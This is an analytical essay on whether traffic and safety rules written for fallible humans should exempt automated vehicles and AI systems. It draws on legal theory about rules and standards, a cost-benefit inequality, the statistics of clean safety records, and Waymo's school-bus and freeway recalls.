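# Rules designed around human unreliability and whether more reliable AI systems should be exempt from them

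## Rules written for unreliable people, and the case for exempting machines

Many laws restrict everyone because some people sometimes misjudge a gap in traffic, doze off, lack training or cut corners. At some junctions drivers may turn left only on a green arrow, even when the road is empty. Airliners carry two pilots although one can fly the aircraft. A doctor must sign to renew a prescription that has not changed in years. Software now does some of this work, and the companies that build it may naturally ask for a machine to be exempt from a rule if it lacks the weakness the rule guards against. The authority must then decide whether the claim is true, how anyone could check it, and what other purposes the rule served. Legal theorists had worked out much of the reasoning before robotaxis existed, because the same problem arises with any rule that binds careful and careless people alike.

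### Why lawmakers accept blunt rules

In legal theory, a *rule* is a requirement fixed in advance that leaves little to judgement, such as "no turn on red". A *standard* is a requirement that someone applies by judgement after the fact, such as "drive with due care". Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrated the difference with a police officer's instructions. If she is told to ticket anyone who drives above 55 miles per hour, she only has to measure speeds. If she is told to "ensure safe driving", she has to decide what safe driving is, and drivers have to guess what she will decide.

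Rules and standards both impose burdens. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treats the precision of a law as a choice that depends on the resources it requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the burdens by who bears them and when. A rule takes more work to write, because the lawmaker has to find the right answer before any case arises. A standard takes more work to follow, because each person has to work out what it requires, and a court may have to do so again. Rules are therefore more useful when the same situation recurs often, and few situations recur as often as a car reaching a junction. Montana used a standard in the 1990s, when its daytime speed limit was whatever was "reasonable and prudent". The state's supreme court struck it down in 1998 because drivers could not tell what it required. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards,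 and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction will shrink this disadvantage of standards. That may be true for people in an office, but a driver going seventy miles an hour is not going to run a search.

Rules typically go wrong by covering the wrong cases. An *over-inclusive* rule forbids some harmless conduct along with the harmful. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road. It is also under-inclusive, since it lets some irresponsible adults drive. Such errors come with having a rule at all, because a requirement that an official may set aside whenever doing so would better serve its purpose is only a rule of thumb.

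Schauer argues for tolerating the errors that rules produce because people who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes about when to depart. A procedure that yields six wrong results in a thousand is better than one that yields ten, even if each of the six looks silly. *Playing By the Rules* (DeCew, 1994), a review of Schauer's book of the same name, lists the sources of the mistakes he had in mind: bias, ignorance, incompetence and confusion.

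This defence applies only to "non-ideal" decision-makers, and Schauer wrote that thinking about rules for ideal ones "verges on the self-contradictory". A machine that judged better than the rule would therefore fall outside it. But Schauer also gives a reason not to accept the maker's word that a machine does so, which he calls the asymmetry of authority. A driver who is sure that the road is clear may be rational in wanting to go, and the authority may be just as rational in forbidding it, because it is legislating for everybody who will ever feel sure. A developer who is sincerely confident in its product is in the same position as the driver.

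Kaplow points out that whether lawmakers settle a law's content beforehand is separate from how detailed they make it, though the two are often confused. "No turn on red, except for vehicles with an approved automated system" is still a rule, only a longer one. Lawmakers can therefore exempt a machine without replacing rules with judgement, but they should weigh the burden of the extra detail.

### What reliability answers, and what it leaves standing

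Most of the human failings behind these rules fall into four kinds, one of which is misperception. In *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues use the example of the British Highway Code's rule 161, which requires drivers to use all mirrors effectively throughout a journey. Drivers need mirrors because their field of vision is limited, and a car with rear-facing sensors may not need any. Alain Kornhauser, a Princeton transport researcher interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*, makes the same argument about stop signs. They give people time to look both ways, but a car with cameras, radar and laser sensors all round can detect within a twentieth of a second whether something is coming, so he questions why it should have to stop.

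Limits on how long truck drivers and pilots may work exist because people get tired, and licences and minimum ages exist because people may lack skill. Self-interest is harder to link to particular rules because it is a factor in nearly all of them. The person who breaks the rule saves time or money, while somebody else bears the risk. Self-interest also distorts what rules require. Gilbert (2015) calls a rule insincere when it demands something other than what the rule-maker prefers, such as a posted limit of 45 from an authority that would like people to drive at 55. Kornhauser describes the same habit among drivers, who all know that they can drive at 64 in a 55 zone without getting a ticket. A machine that obeys an insincere rule exactly does something that nobody wanted. When the supplier Delphi sent a prototype automated Audi from San Francisco to New York, it kept to every posted limit,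 held up traffic, and drew rude gestures most of the way.

Automation deals well with fatigue and, in good conditions, with misperception. It mostly moves self-interest from the human operator, who may want to get home early, to the company that tunes the program, which may earn more from each extra trip.

The same rules also make conduct predictable to other people, a purpose unrelated to anyone's failings. A pedestrian steps off the kerb because she expects cars to stop at the sign. She can't see what a particular car's radar has detected. Kornhauser concedes this point. In a simulation by Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, connected robot cars cross a multilane intersection without stopping, but he says that if one person in a 1954 Chevrolet joins them, "the whole thing breaks down".

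Rules also make enforcement easier, because an officer can see whether a car stopped but not whether its sensors had a clear view. They also establish who is responsible for harm. McLachlan and colleagues ask what happens to the driver's duty to keep children's seat belts fastened when there is no driver. The duty might pass to the car, which would not move until the belts were fastened, or to the nearest adult passenger. Until a legislator assigns the duty, nobody has it, however well the car drives.

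Schauer adds that rules also allocate power. Most people would object if Congress rewrote the Constitution by ordinary statute, even if they thought the new text was better, because Congress doesn't have the authority to do that. A company that decides for itself which safety rules its product no longer needs is open to the same objection, even if it is right about the product.

### The basic inequality

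Suppose that a rule costs *c* each time someone follows it (the wait at the light, the second salary, the doctor's fee) and prevents a harm *H* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The rule is worth keeping when

*pH* > *c*.

Now take an actor with a lower *p*, low enough that *pH* falls below *c*. Exempting that actor saves *c* and costs *pH* each time. The saving has to cover one more expense, since somebody must verify the low *p* and then police two classes of actor where there used to be one. Call that expense *v* per use. The exemption is worth having only if

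*c* − *pH* > *v*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a full stop at a sign costs ten cents in time and fuel and the crash it prevents costs $50,000. The break-even probability of a crash is then *c*/*H*, or one in 500,000. For drivers who would crash once in 100,000 crossings without stopping, skipping the stop saves ten cents but causes an expected loss of 50 cents, so the sign stays. For a machine that would crash once in two million, the expected loss is 2.5 cents, so each skipped stop gains 7.5 cents. A fleet that skips a million stops a year gains $75,000, which does not justify the exemption if testing and enforcement cost $200,000 a year. At ten million stops, the gain is $750,000 and the exemption is worthwhile. Most of the cost of verification does not depend on the number of uses, which is one reason to expect large operators to request exemptions.

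Here *p* is the probability of harm in the situations where the rule constrains the actor, once the rule is removed. A car that has always stopped at stop signs may have an excellent safety record and still have produced no evidence about crossing without stopping. Even a very good overall accident rate is therefore weak support for a particular exemption. Also, *pH* covers only the harm that the actor's own errors would cause. If exempting a car also confuses pedestrians, or leaves injured people with nobody to sue, those losses also count against the exemption, and a better sensor does not reduce them.

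### Fitting the law to the actor

If the trouble with rules is that they ignore differences between people, and computers can now measure those differences, lawmakers could write finer rules for everybody. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that lawmakers would do so, with machines translating a legislative goal into "micro-directives", a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every possible scenario. A person facing a choice would get an instruction that is clear, like a rule, and fits the circumstances, like a standard. Casey and Niblett hold that this gives the benefits of both forms without the drawbacks of either.

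Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), in *Personalized Law*, extend the idea from circumstances to individual people. University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), an article about the book, describes how speed limits might work. A novice driving in an unfamiliar city in the rain would get a lower limit than an experienced driver on a familiar road in sunshine. Ben-Shahar points to some 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States and says that a hypothetical 30% cut would save 12,000 lives. An exemption for machines seems more modest, since it would create two classes of driver instead of millions, but it rests on the same premise and faces the same objections.

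In a chapter called *Manipulation* (2021), Ben-Shahar and Porat consider the objection that people will game rules that vary with personal traits. People might fake the trait that earns a lighter rule, act through someone who has it, or decline to improve if improvement would bring heavier duties. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that each trait usually changes a legal command only slightly, so faking one gains little, and that where the gain is large the law can rely on traits nobody can fake. With machines, the incentive to improve is reversed, because improvement brings lighter duties and gives developers good reason to invest. Faking becomes a bigger problem, because an exemption typically depends on a single finding that the system is reliable enough, and a developer that knows the test can tune the product to it. The reply about small effects therefore fails, and the law has to rely on inputs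 that can't be faked, which in practice means evidence that the developer neither selects nor controls.

A law that lets only one of two cars through the same red light also raises a question of equality. *Personalization and Distributive Justice*, another chapter of the book, argues that the law can give different people different commands and still treat them equally, as long as the differences are proportionate to relevant attributes. Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal*, doubts that "to each their own law" would be law at all, and says it would subject people to what he calls the unregulated say-so of the machine. Medicine gains from fitting the treatment to the patient because nobody benefits from patients taking the same pill, but law often aims at uniformity itself, as with which side of the road people drive on. His harder case is the voting age. Teenagers mature at different rates, and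 an algorithm might estimate each one's maturity, but he thinks a single age is still the better rule because a community ought not to hand out votes on such grounds.

Endicott does, however, accept general rules that draw finer distinctions, such as an income tax in place of a poll tax. An exemption open to any system that passes a published test is a general rule of that sort, whereas one that a regulator negotiates privately with a single company is much closer to what he fears. On this view, the equality objection bears more on how authorities grant exemptions than on whether they may grant them.

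The remaining objection is that a champion rally driver must wait for the green arrow like everyone else, so skill should not exempt software either. Experts do get some exemptions, by class and after examination. A pilot with an instrument rating, for example, may fly through cloud when other private pilots may not. The inequality explains most of the rest of the difference between experts and software. Testing the rally driver exempts only one driver, so *v* is large for each use, while testing one version of a program exempts every car that runs it. Her *p* also changes with sleep and mood, and, as Schauer observes, even a rational person is likely to overestimate her own judgement.

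Tailored law could relax some rules for skilled people, but it would also demand more of them. In a lecture on *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar (2022) said that it would hold skilled doctors to higher standards of care. On that logic, a car that can see in every direction might be allowed to skip the full stop, yet be at fault for hitting a cyclist whom no human driver could have seen. Companies that ask for such exemptions seldom ask for the added duty as well.

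### Forms of relief

A rule stays in force even when the reason for it disappears. *Rules and Reversibility* notes that precise wording leaves judges little room to ask whether current conditions still warrant a rule, and that legislatures sometimes choose such wording for that reason. Someone therefore has to grant relief from the rule, and there are several ways to do so.

An *exemption* is formal permission for a named party or class not to follow a rule, usually with conditions and an end date. A *waiver* is a short-term exemption, often granted on less evidence. In American truck-safety law, the section of the U.S. Code titled *Waivers, exemptions, and pilot programs* limits a waiver to three months and to a unique, non-emergency event. The law also allows pilot programmes, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) runs under strict controls to collect data on alternatives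 to its rules. The regulation (reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller) limits a pilot to three years and requires a plan for comparing safety performance to be in place before the pilot starts. A *regulatory sandbox* is a broader version of a pilot programme, in which an authority suspends chosen rules for a supervised trial, as Utah has done for software that renews prescriptions.

Applying the inequality requires evidence about behavior without the rule, which can come only from simulation or from places where the rule is off. Trials of this kind can provide that evidence by suspending the rule in a small, monitored and reversible way.

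Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, without needing approval beforehand. The rules still apply, but the maker does the first check.

The truck statute and regulations set one test for waivers, exemptions and pilots: the relief must be likely to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or greater than" the level without it. This *equivalent level of safety* is stricter than the inequality because it allows no loss of safety, however large the saving. The test also needs a *comparator*, the performance against which the machine is measured, and the choice of comparator can decide the result. Suppose that a person who stops at the sign crashes once in a million crossings, and a machine that does not stop crashes once in two million. The machine looks twice as safe as the person. But if the same machine would crash only once in ten million crossings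 when it does stop, exempting it makes the road more dangerous than holding it to the rule. The right comparator is whichever would be on the road if the authority refused the exemption, either the human driver or the same machine obeying the stop sign.

Schauer describes another option that needs no advance permission. The authority keeps the rule and imposes no penalty when a breach turns out for the best, but a very severe one when it does not. Anyone considering a breach must therefore be nearly certain of the outcome. A developer confident in its system would have to risk the penalty to act on that confidence. But a fine does not undo a death, and a small company can go bankrupt before paying it.

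### How much a clean record proves

Requests for relief often rest on a run of uses without a failure. How much does such a run show? If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

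*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, applies the rule to its planned sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 3/1,250, or 2.4 in a thousand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, adds that "no events" means little unless the reader knows how carefully and for how long researchers looked for them.

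By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3*H*/*c* clean trials to show that *p* is below the break-even *c*/*H*. With the invented stop-sign figures, that is 1.5 million crossings without a crash. Even the good machine in that example, which crashes once in two million crossings, would have only a 47% chance of completing that many without a crash. A single crash raises the upper bound on *p* from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the trial has to run longer. When *H* is the loss of an airliner full of people, a clean record alone will hardly ever be enough.

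### Why copies fail together

The formula assumes independent trials, but copies of the same software can fail together. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables many units, or a system and its backup, at the same time. Suppose a city has a thousand taxis whose human drivers each make a serious error on one day in a thousand. The city sees about one error a day, and ten on the same day roughly once in ten million days. Now suppose all the taxis run the same program, and some condition triggers a flaw in every copy on one day in a thousand. Each taxi still averages one error per thousand days, but all thousand now fail on the same day, about once every three years. Ambulances can get round one stalled car, but a thousand stalled at once are likely to do far more than a thousand times the harm. *H* in the inequality is therefore no longer fixed, and an average failure rate understates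 the risk.

Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem for backups. If two systems each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in ten thousand uses, a hundred times as often. Many rules that require a second person exist to secure independence, and a second copy of the same program provides very little of it.

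People sometimes fail together too, on black ice or at a badly signed junction, and software has the offsetting advantage that one repair can fix every copy overnight. Still, the evidence from AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) suggests that shared failure is common among them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. This distinction matters for an exemption because its conditions can exclude the tasks where failure is predictable, once someone has found them, while a retry or a second copy helps only against random failures.

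*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) suggests that repeated attempts help with some tasks but not others. It ran thirteen agents three times on each of a set of data analysis tasks. On ordinary tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in 54% of cases and all three times in 31%, so another attempt could help. On a harder class of 18 tasks, eleven of the thirteen agents never got all three attempts right on any task. GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed all 54 of their attempts at that class, so a second copy of either, used as a backup, would have failed too.

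## Left turns allowed only on a green arrow

The left-turn arrow is a good first test of the case for exempting machines because traffic engineers have counted the crashes it prevents and, in some places, the crashes that followed when they relaxed the rule. In countries that drive on the right, a driver turning left crosses the oncoming lanes and then a crosswalk. A signal can manage this in three ways. With *yield on green*, the driver has an ordinary green light and turns when she finds a gap. With *arrow plus yield*, she first gets a green arrow while oncoming traffic waits at a red light, and then an ordinary green light, when she may still turn through gaps. With *arrow only*, she may turn only on the green arrow and must wait at a red one the rest of the time. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) guide *Signalized Intersections* calls these permissive-only, protected-permissive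 and protected-only phasing.

A driver who must yield on a left turn has to estimate the speed and distance of oncoming cars, often while a vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite direction blocks part of her view. She may take a gap that is too short, or watch the traffic so closely that she misses a pedestrian. Impatient drivers behind her make both errors more likely. An arrow-only signal removes the decision about gaps, and it protects pedestrians if their signal stays red during the arrow.

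Engineers use arrow-only signals sparingly. Under Arizona Department of Transportation's *Left Turn Signal Phasing* (2019), they may consider some form of arrow after four reported left-turn crashes on one approach in a year, or six in two years. They may also consider one based on traffic volume if more than two vehicles turn left per signal cycle at the peak hour and the average delay is at least 35 seconds. In either case, the policy tells engineers to consider arrow plus yield before arrow only. Junctions with arrow-only signals therefore tend to be ones where somebody has already concluded that drivers choose gaps in oncoming traffic badly.

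### Crashes prevented and seconds lost

Engineers estimate how a change will affect safety by multiplying expected crashes by a *crash modification factor*. A factor of 0.3 means a 70% reduction, and 1.0 means no effect. *Evaluation of Protected Left-Turn Phasing and Leading Pedestrian Intervals Effects* (Lyon, 2018) cites two factors suggested by the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer for crashes between left-turning and oncoming vehicles: 0.3 for adding a protected phase, and 1.0 for going from yield on green to arrow plus yield. If both are right, nearly all of the benefit comes from forbidding drivers to choose their own gaps, and adding an arrow while still letting them do so has little effect. Lyon and colleagues had earlier estimated factors of 0.75 and 0.88 for two signals that give left-turning drivers a head start, which are reductions of 25% and 12%.

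*Safety Evaluation of Protected Left-Turn Phasing and Leading Pedestrian Intervals* (Goughnour, Carter and colleagues, 2018), an FHWA-sponsored study, used data from Chicago, New York, Charlotte and Toronto. It used an empirical Bayes method, which combines each junction's own record with that of similar junctions to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the change. A simple before-and-after count would mislead, because cities tend to add arrows after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Injury crashes between vehicles fell. Pedestrian crashes showed no statistically significant change overall, although the arrows may have helped more where over 5,500 pedestrians a day were crossing. The study also found that giving pedestrians a few seconds' head start cut pedestrian crashes by 13%.

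The study's crash modification factors vary a good deal depending on which crashes or sites are included. CMF Clearinghouse's *Change permissive left-turn phasing to protected only or protected/permissive* lists a factor of 0.67, with a standard error of 0.11. Other entries in the Clearinghouse give 0.94 and 0.79, though the 0.79 estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The study also pooled signals that allow left turns only on an arrow with signals that also allow them after yielding, so if Hauer is right, its factors understate the effect of a strict red arrow.

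The most relevant evidence comes from junctions that relaxed this rule. Many American cities have installed a flashing yellow arrow, which lets drivers turn after yielding. An FHWA summary of earlier research reports that left-turn crashes fell at some of these junctions but rose by about 120% to more than 300% at others. The summary is unclear about which junctions got worse, but they were almost certainly the ones that had been arrow-only. Hauer's factor supports that reading, because if a strict arrow cuts crashes to 0.3 of their former number, removing it should multiply them by about 3.3, an increase of 233%. Relaxing this rule therefore has a large and fairly predictable effect on crashes among human drivers.

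The delay is easier to work out. Suppose a signal repeats every 90 seconds and shows a green left-turn arrow for 15 of them. A driver who arrives at a random moment finds the arrow red with probability 75/90 and then waits 37.5 seconds on average, so her expected wait is about 31 seconds, not counting any queue. If she could turn after yielding to oncoming traffic, she could save nearly all of that time on an empty road at night, but at rush hour there may be no gap.

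### The inequality at one junction

Suppose that 1,000 drivers a day turn left at a junction that just meets Arizona's threshold, with four left-turn crashes a year on one approach. They crash once in about 91,000 turns. If an arrow-only signal prevents 70% of those crashes, it prevents one for every 130,000 turns. Assume also that the average crash costs $100,000, that the red arrow adds 20 seconds to each turn, and that a driver's time is worth $18 an hour. The arrow then prevents 77 cents of expected harm per turn for ten cents of delay. This satisfies the inequality *pH* > *c*, in which the expected harm a rule prevents exceeds the cost of following it, so the arrow is clearly worth having for human drivers.

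If an automated car crashed a fifth as often as human drivers, skipping the arrow would still cause 15 cents of expected harm per turn to save ten cents. If it crashed a tenth as often, the harm would fall to 7.7 cents, and each turn would save a net 2.3 cents before the cost of testing and enforcement. To break even, the car could cause no more than one preventable crash in a million turns, which is between seven and eight times better than human drivers.

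The result depends mostly on the car's own *p* at an arrow-only junction, which is far less certain than the other inputs. Because the car has always waited for the arrow there, its *p* could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below the human figure to almost nothing. A city can estimate the delay from its signal timings and the cost of a crash from its own records, and if either estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the break-even point shifts only by a factor of two.

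Some evidence about *p* is available without an exemption, because automated cars already turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic at yield-on-green junctions. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million turns without a preventable crash. A thousand cars that each made ten such turns a day would reach that total in 300 days. But the car that crashes a tenth as often as people would have only a 10% chance of making that many turns without a preventable crash. These turns would also make the car look safer than it would be at arrow-only junctions, because engineers put arrow-only signals where gaps are harder to judge. A good overall crash record, such as the one Waymo reports, is even weaker evidence.

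### What the calculation leaves out

At many junctions, pedestrians get their walk signal while the left-turn arrow is red, so that turning cars stay out of the crosswalk. An exempt car would turn while they are crossing. Even if the car detects everyone and stops in time, a person halfway across cannot know that it will, and may jump back into the path of another vehicle. An oncoming driver with a green light may also brake hard for a car that seems to be running the red, and could be hit from behind. These crashes might not appear in the exempt car's record, because it might not be one of the vehicles that collide.

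A large vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite side can hide the lane beyond it from a roof-mounted laser as completely as from a human driver, however good the laser is. If the program waits until the lane is visible, the exemption saves little time at the junctions with the worst views. A less cautious program would edge forward. The company chooses how cautious the program is, and it earns more from shorter trips.

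Exemptions would also make enforcement harder. An officer or camera now needs to check only the arrow's colour and the car's position. With exemptions, the officer would also have to know whether the car belongs to an approved fleet and, if a person can also drive it, whether the software was driving at the time. Exterior lights could show both, but the driver or operator of any unmarked car that turned on red could still claim an exemption until somebody checked.

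Human drivers may also copy the exempt cars. A driver waiting at a red arrow who sees the car ahead turn safely will probably be tempted to follow, and she may not notice that the car had no driver. If a million exempt turns saved $23,000, as in the example above, one crash by an imitator would cancel the gain from more than four million of them.

### Turning on red, and changing the signal instead

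American law on right turns has the opposite default. *Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, part of the national signal manual, allows a driver to turn right at a steady red light after stopping, unless a "no turn on red" sign forbids it. The usual worry is that a driver looking left for a gap in the traffic won't see somebody stepping off the kerb on her right. Sensors that cover every direction at once address that error, and a right turn crosses no oncoming lane, so the case for an exemption looks stronger than at a red arrow.

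But cities also post these signs where a building hides the cross traffic, and there the car may not see any better than a human driver. They also post them where pedestrians have the whole junction to themselves for part of the signal cycle and expect every vehicle to stay stopped. The sign looks the same in both places, so a sensible exemption would have to be limited to listed junctions, and somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

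A city can recover much of the time lost waiting to turn left without exempting anyone. It can replace the red arrow with a flashing yellow one when traffic is light and go back to red for the rest of the day. Everyone saves time and sees the same signal, and police don't need a list of exempt vehicles. An exemption would then save time only at busy hours, when gaps in traffic are scarce and mistakes are more likely.

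Engineers at North Carolina State University have proposed a more ambitious change, a "white phase" for junctions with many automated cars. The cars would communicate with one another and with the signal to agree on an order of crossing. A white light would then come on, meaning that human drivers should follow the vehicle in front and stop if it stops. Drivers who copied the car ahead would then be obeying the signal rather than creating a hazard. Traffic would also stay more predictable than under a private exemption, because everyone could see from the signal that the rule had changed. However, the white phase would do little good without a large share of connected cars, and the published support for it comes from computer simulations.

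### Whether automated cars keep simpler rules

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have exempted automated cars from traffic signals that control turns. In California, a company that wants to charge passengers must certify that its vehicles can obey all the rules of the road, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Experience with one of the simplest of those rules suggests that a vehicle able to obey a rule may still break it.

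When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly failed to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation that October after one of them drove round a stopped bus in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that earlier incidents were likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In an email to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the company had stopped running its cars at the times when students board and leave school buses, as the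 district had requested.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed in December 2025, explains the fault. Waymo's software included a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The cars had recognised the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but the instruction to keep out of its way then overrode the instruction to wait.

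The fault affected all 3,067 vehicles with the release. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It finished installing a correction on 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The feature had caused no such trouble before August, so evidence from earlier versions would have given no warning. An authority that exempted a car from a turn signal because of its driving record would have to decide which software updates cancel the exemption. A change to how the car predicts oncoming traffic would surely be one of them.

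Violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's automated driving system is Level 4, meaning that it does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over, but here it relied on a person's advice, which was wrong.

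Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one following it. The last driver may have been copying the robotaxi or doing what everybody else was doing. Compared with the drivers present, the Waymo car would look no worse than average. That would do little to reassure a parent, and it suggests why the average driver is a poor standard for a rule that is meant to have no exceptions.

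In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, since the later incidents may have happened mostly in the winter. The inquiry could lead to another recall, and the NTSB's own investigation was still open.

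### Tickets for a car without a driver

A driver who turns on a red arrow gets a ticket, pays a fine, and can eventually lose her licence. Police in San Bruno, California, found that they could not apply these penalties to a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Land Line reports that the department wrote that its citation books "don't have a box for robot."

A summer 2024 version of California's Assembly Bill 1777 would have made manufacturers liable for any violation by their autonomous vehicles. The Judicial Council of California (2024) opposed that version. The final law, passed that year, instead lets an officer who sees a violation issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" with the time, place, licence plate and alleged offence. Under the law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption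 that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it.

The procedure took effect on 1 July 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires the company to pass on each notice within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the incident as dangerous (*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A company that fails to do so can lose its permit. But the violation itself carries no set penalty, and police need not send the DMV a copy, according to the California State Assembly briefing. The regulator therefore depends on the company to report its own offences. Anyone judging a request for an exemption would need to know how often automated cars break particular rules, but the notices omit violations that no officer saw, and the DMV may never receive those that a company fails to pass on.

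Fines might not have changed much anyway. Waymo does get parking tickets, because they are issued to the vehicle, and Electrek (2026) found that its cars had collected 577 at one address near San Francisco's Fisherman's Wharf. A person who got that many tickets in one spot would presumably park elsewhere, but Waymo's cars kept parking there. For a large company, the fines may be a tolerable price for a convenient place to pick up passengers.

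The DMV has stronger power over companies through their permits. Until 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it seldom did. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced more targeted powers, including limits on a fleet's size, speed and locations. The DMV's next big intervention again involved simple rules, this time about closed roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). In November, after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, the DMV declared an "imminent hazard" and ordered the company off California's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California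 freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five American areas where it had offered it, including three outside California that the order did not cover.

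## The driving licence and the safety record of robotaxis

California could order Waymo off the freeways because the company drives under a permit, its equivalent of a driving licence. Regulators grant permits and licences on very different evidence. A learner in Britain passes a theory test and then drives for about 40 minutes with an examiner. She can pass without meeting an ambulance, a flooded road or a child running after a ball. The test samples a few skills, and the examiner infers the rest from knowing what people are like. Somebody who can handle a busy roundabout can almost certainly recognise a child, guess where the child is going and see why it matters.

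That inference fails for software, because a program can have some of a human driver's abilities without the others. It can judge gaps in traffic better than any examiner and still lack something that every learner has. Waymo's cars recognised stopped school buses and then drove past them. No driving test checks whether a learner would do what a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did in 2023, when it hit a woman, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it.

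Wrongly passing a program also does more damage than wrongly passing one learner, because every copy of the program has the weakness the examiner missed. And the test result may go out of date sooner, because a company may replace the program several times a year, while a new driver changes little in a few months.

### Staged permits and safety cases

California requires a series of permits rather than a single test. The DMV issues one for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use (deployment). A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Each stage exposes the public to a little more risk and should produce evidence for deciding whether to allow the next.

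That evidence can be thin. The DMV's April 2025 draft rules set a minimum of 50,000 test miles per stage for cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the human rate in Waymo's cities at 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 60 per million, about fifteen times the human rate. An average human driver would have an 82% chance of driving that far without a crash. The minimum can therefore catch a very bad program, but probably not one somewhat worse than human drivers.

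Companies also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car poses no unreasonable risk", into claims about particular hazards, like a pedestrian hidden by a van or a failed sensor. The company sets a pass mark for each hazard and attaches its test results. Waymo says it checks every candidate release against such criteria before putting it on the road.

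Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades, but they can miss serious hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fatal hazard, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer writing a safety case for its own robotaxis can easily make the same mistake, so regulators also need evidence from the road.

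### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving it would take to show that automated cars kill no more often than people do. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an automated car's rate is no higher takes a run without a death of about

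3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

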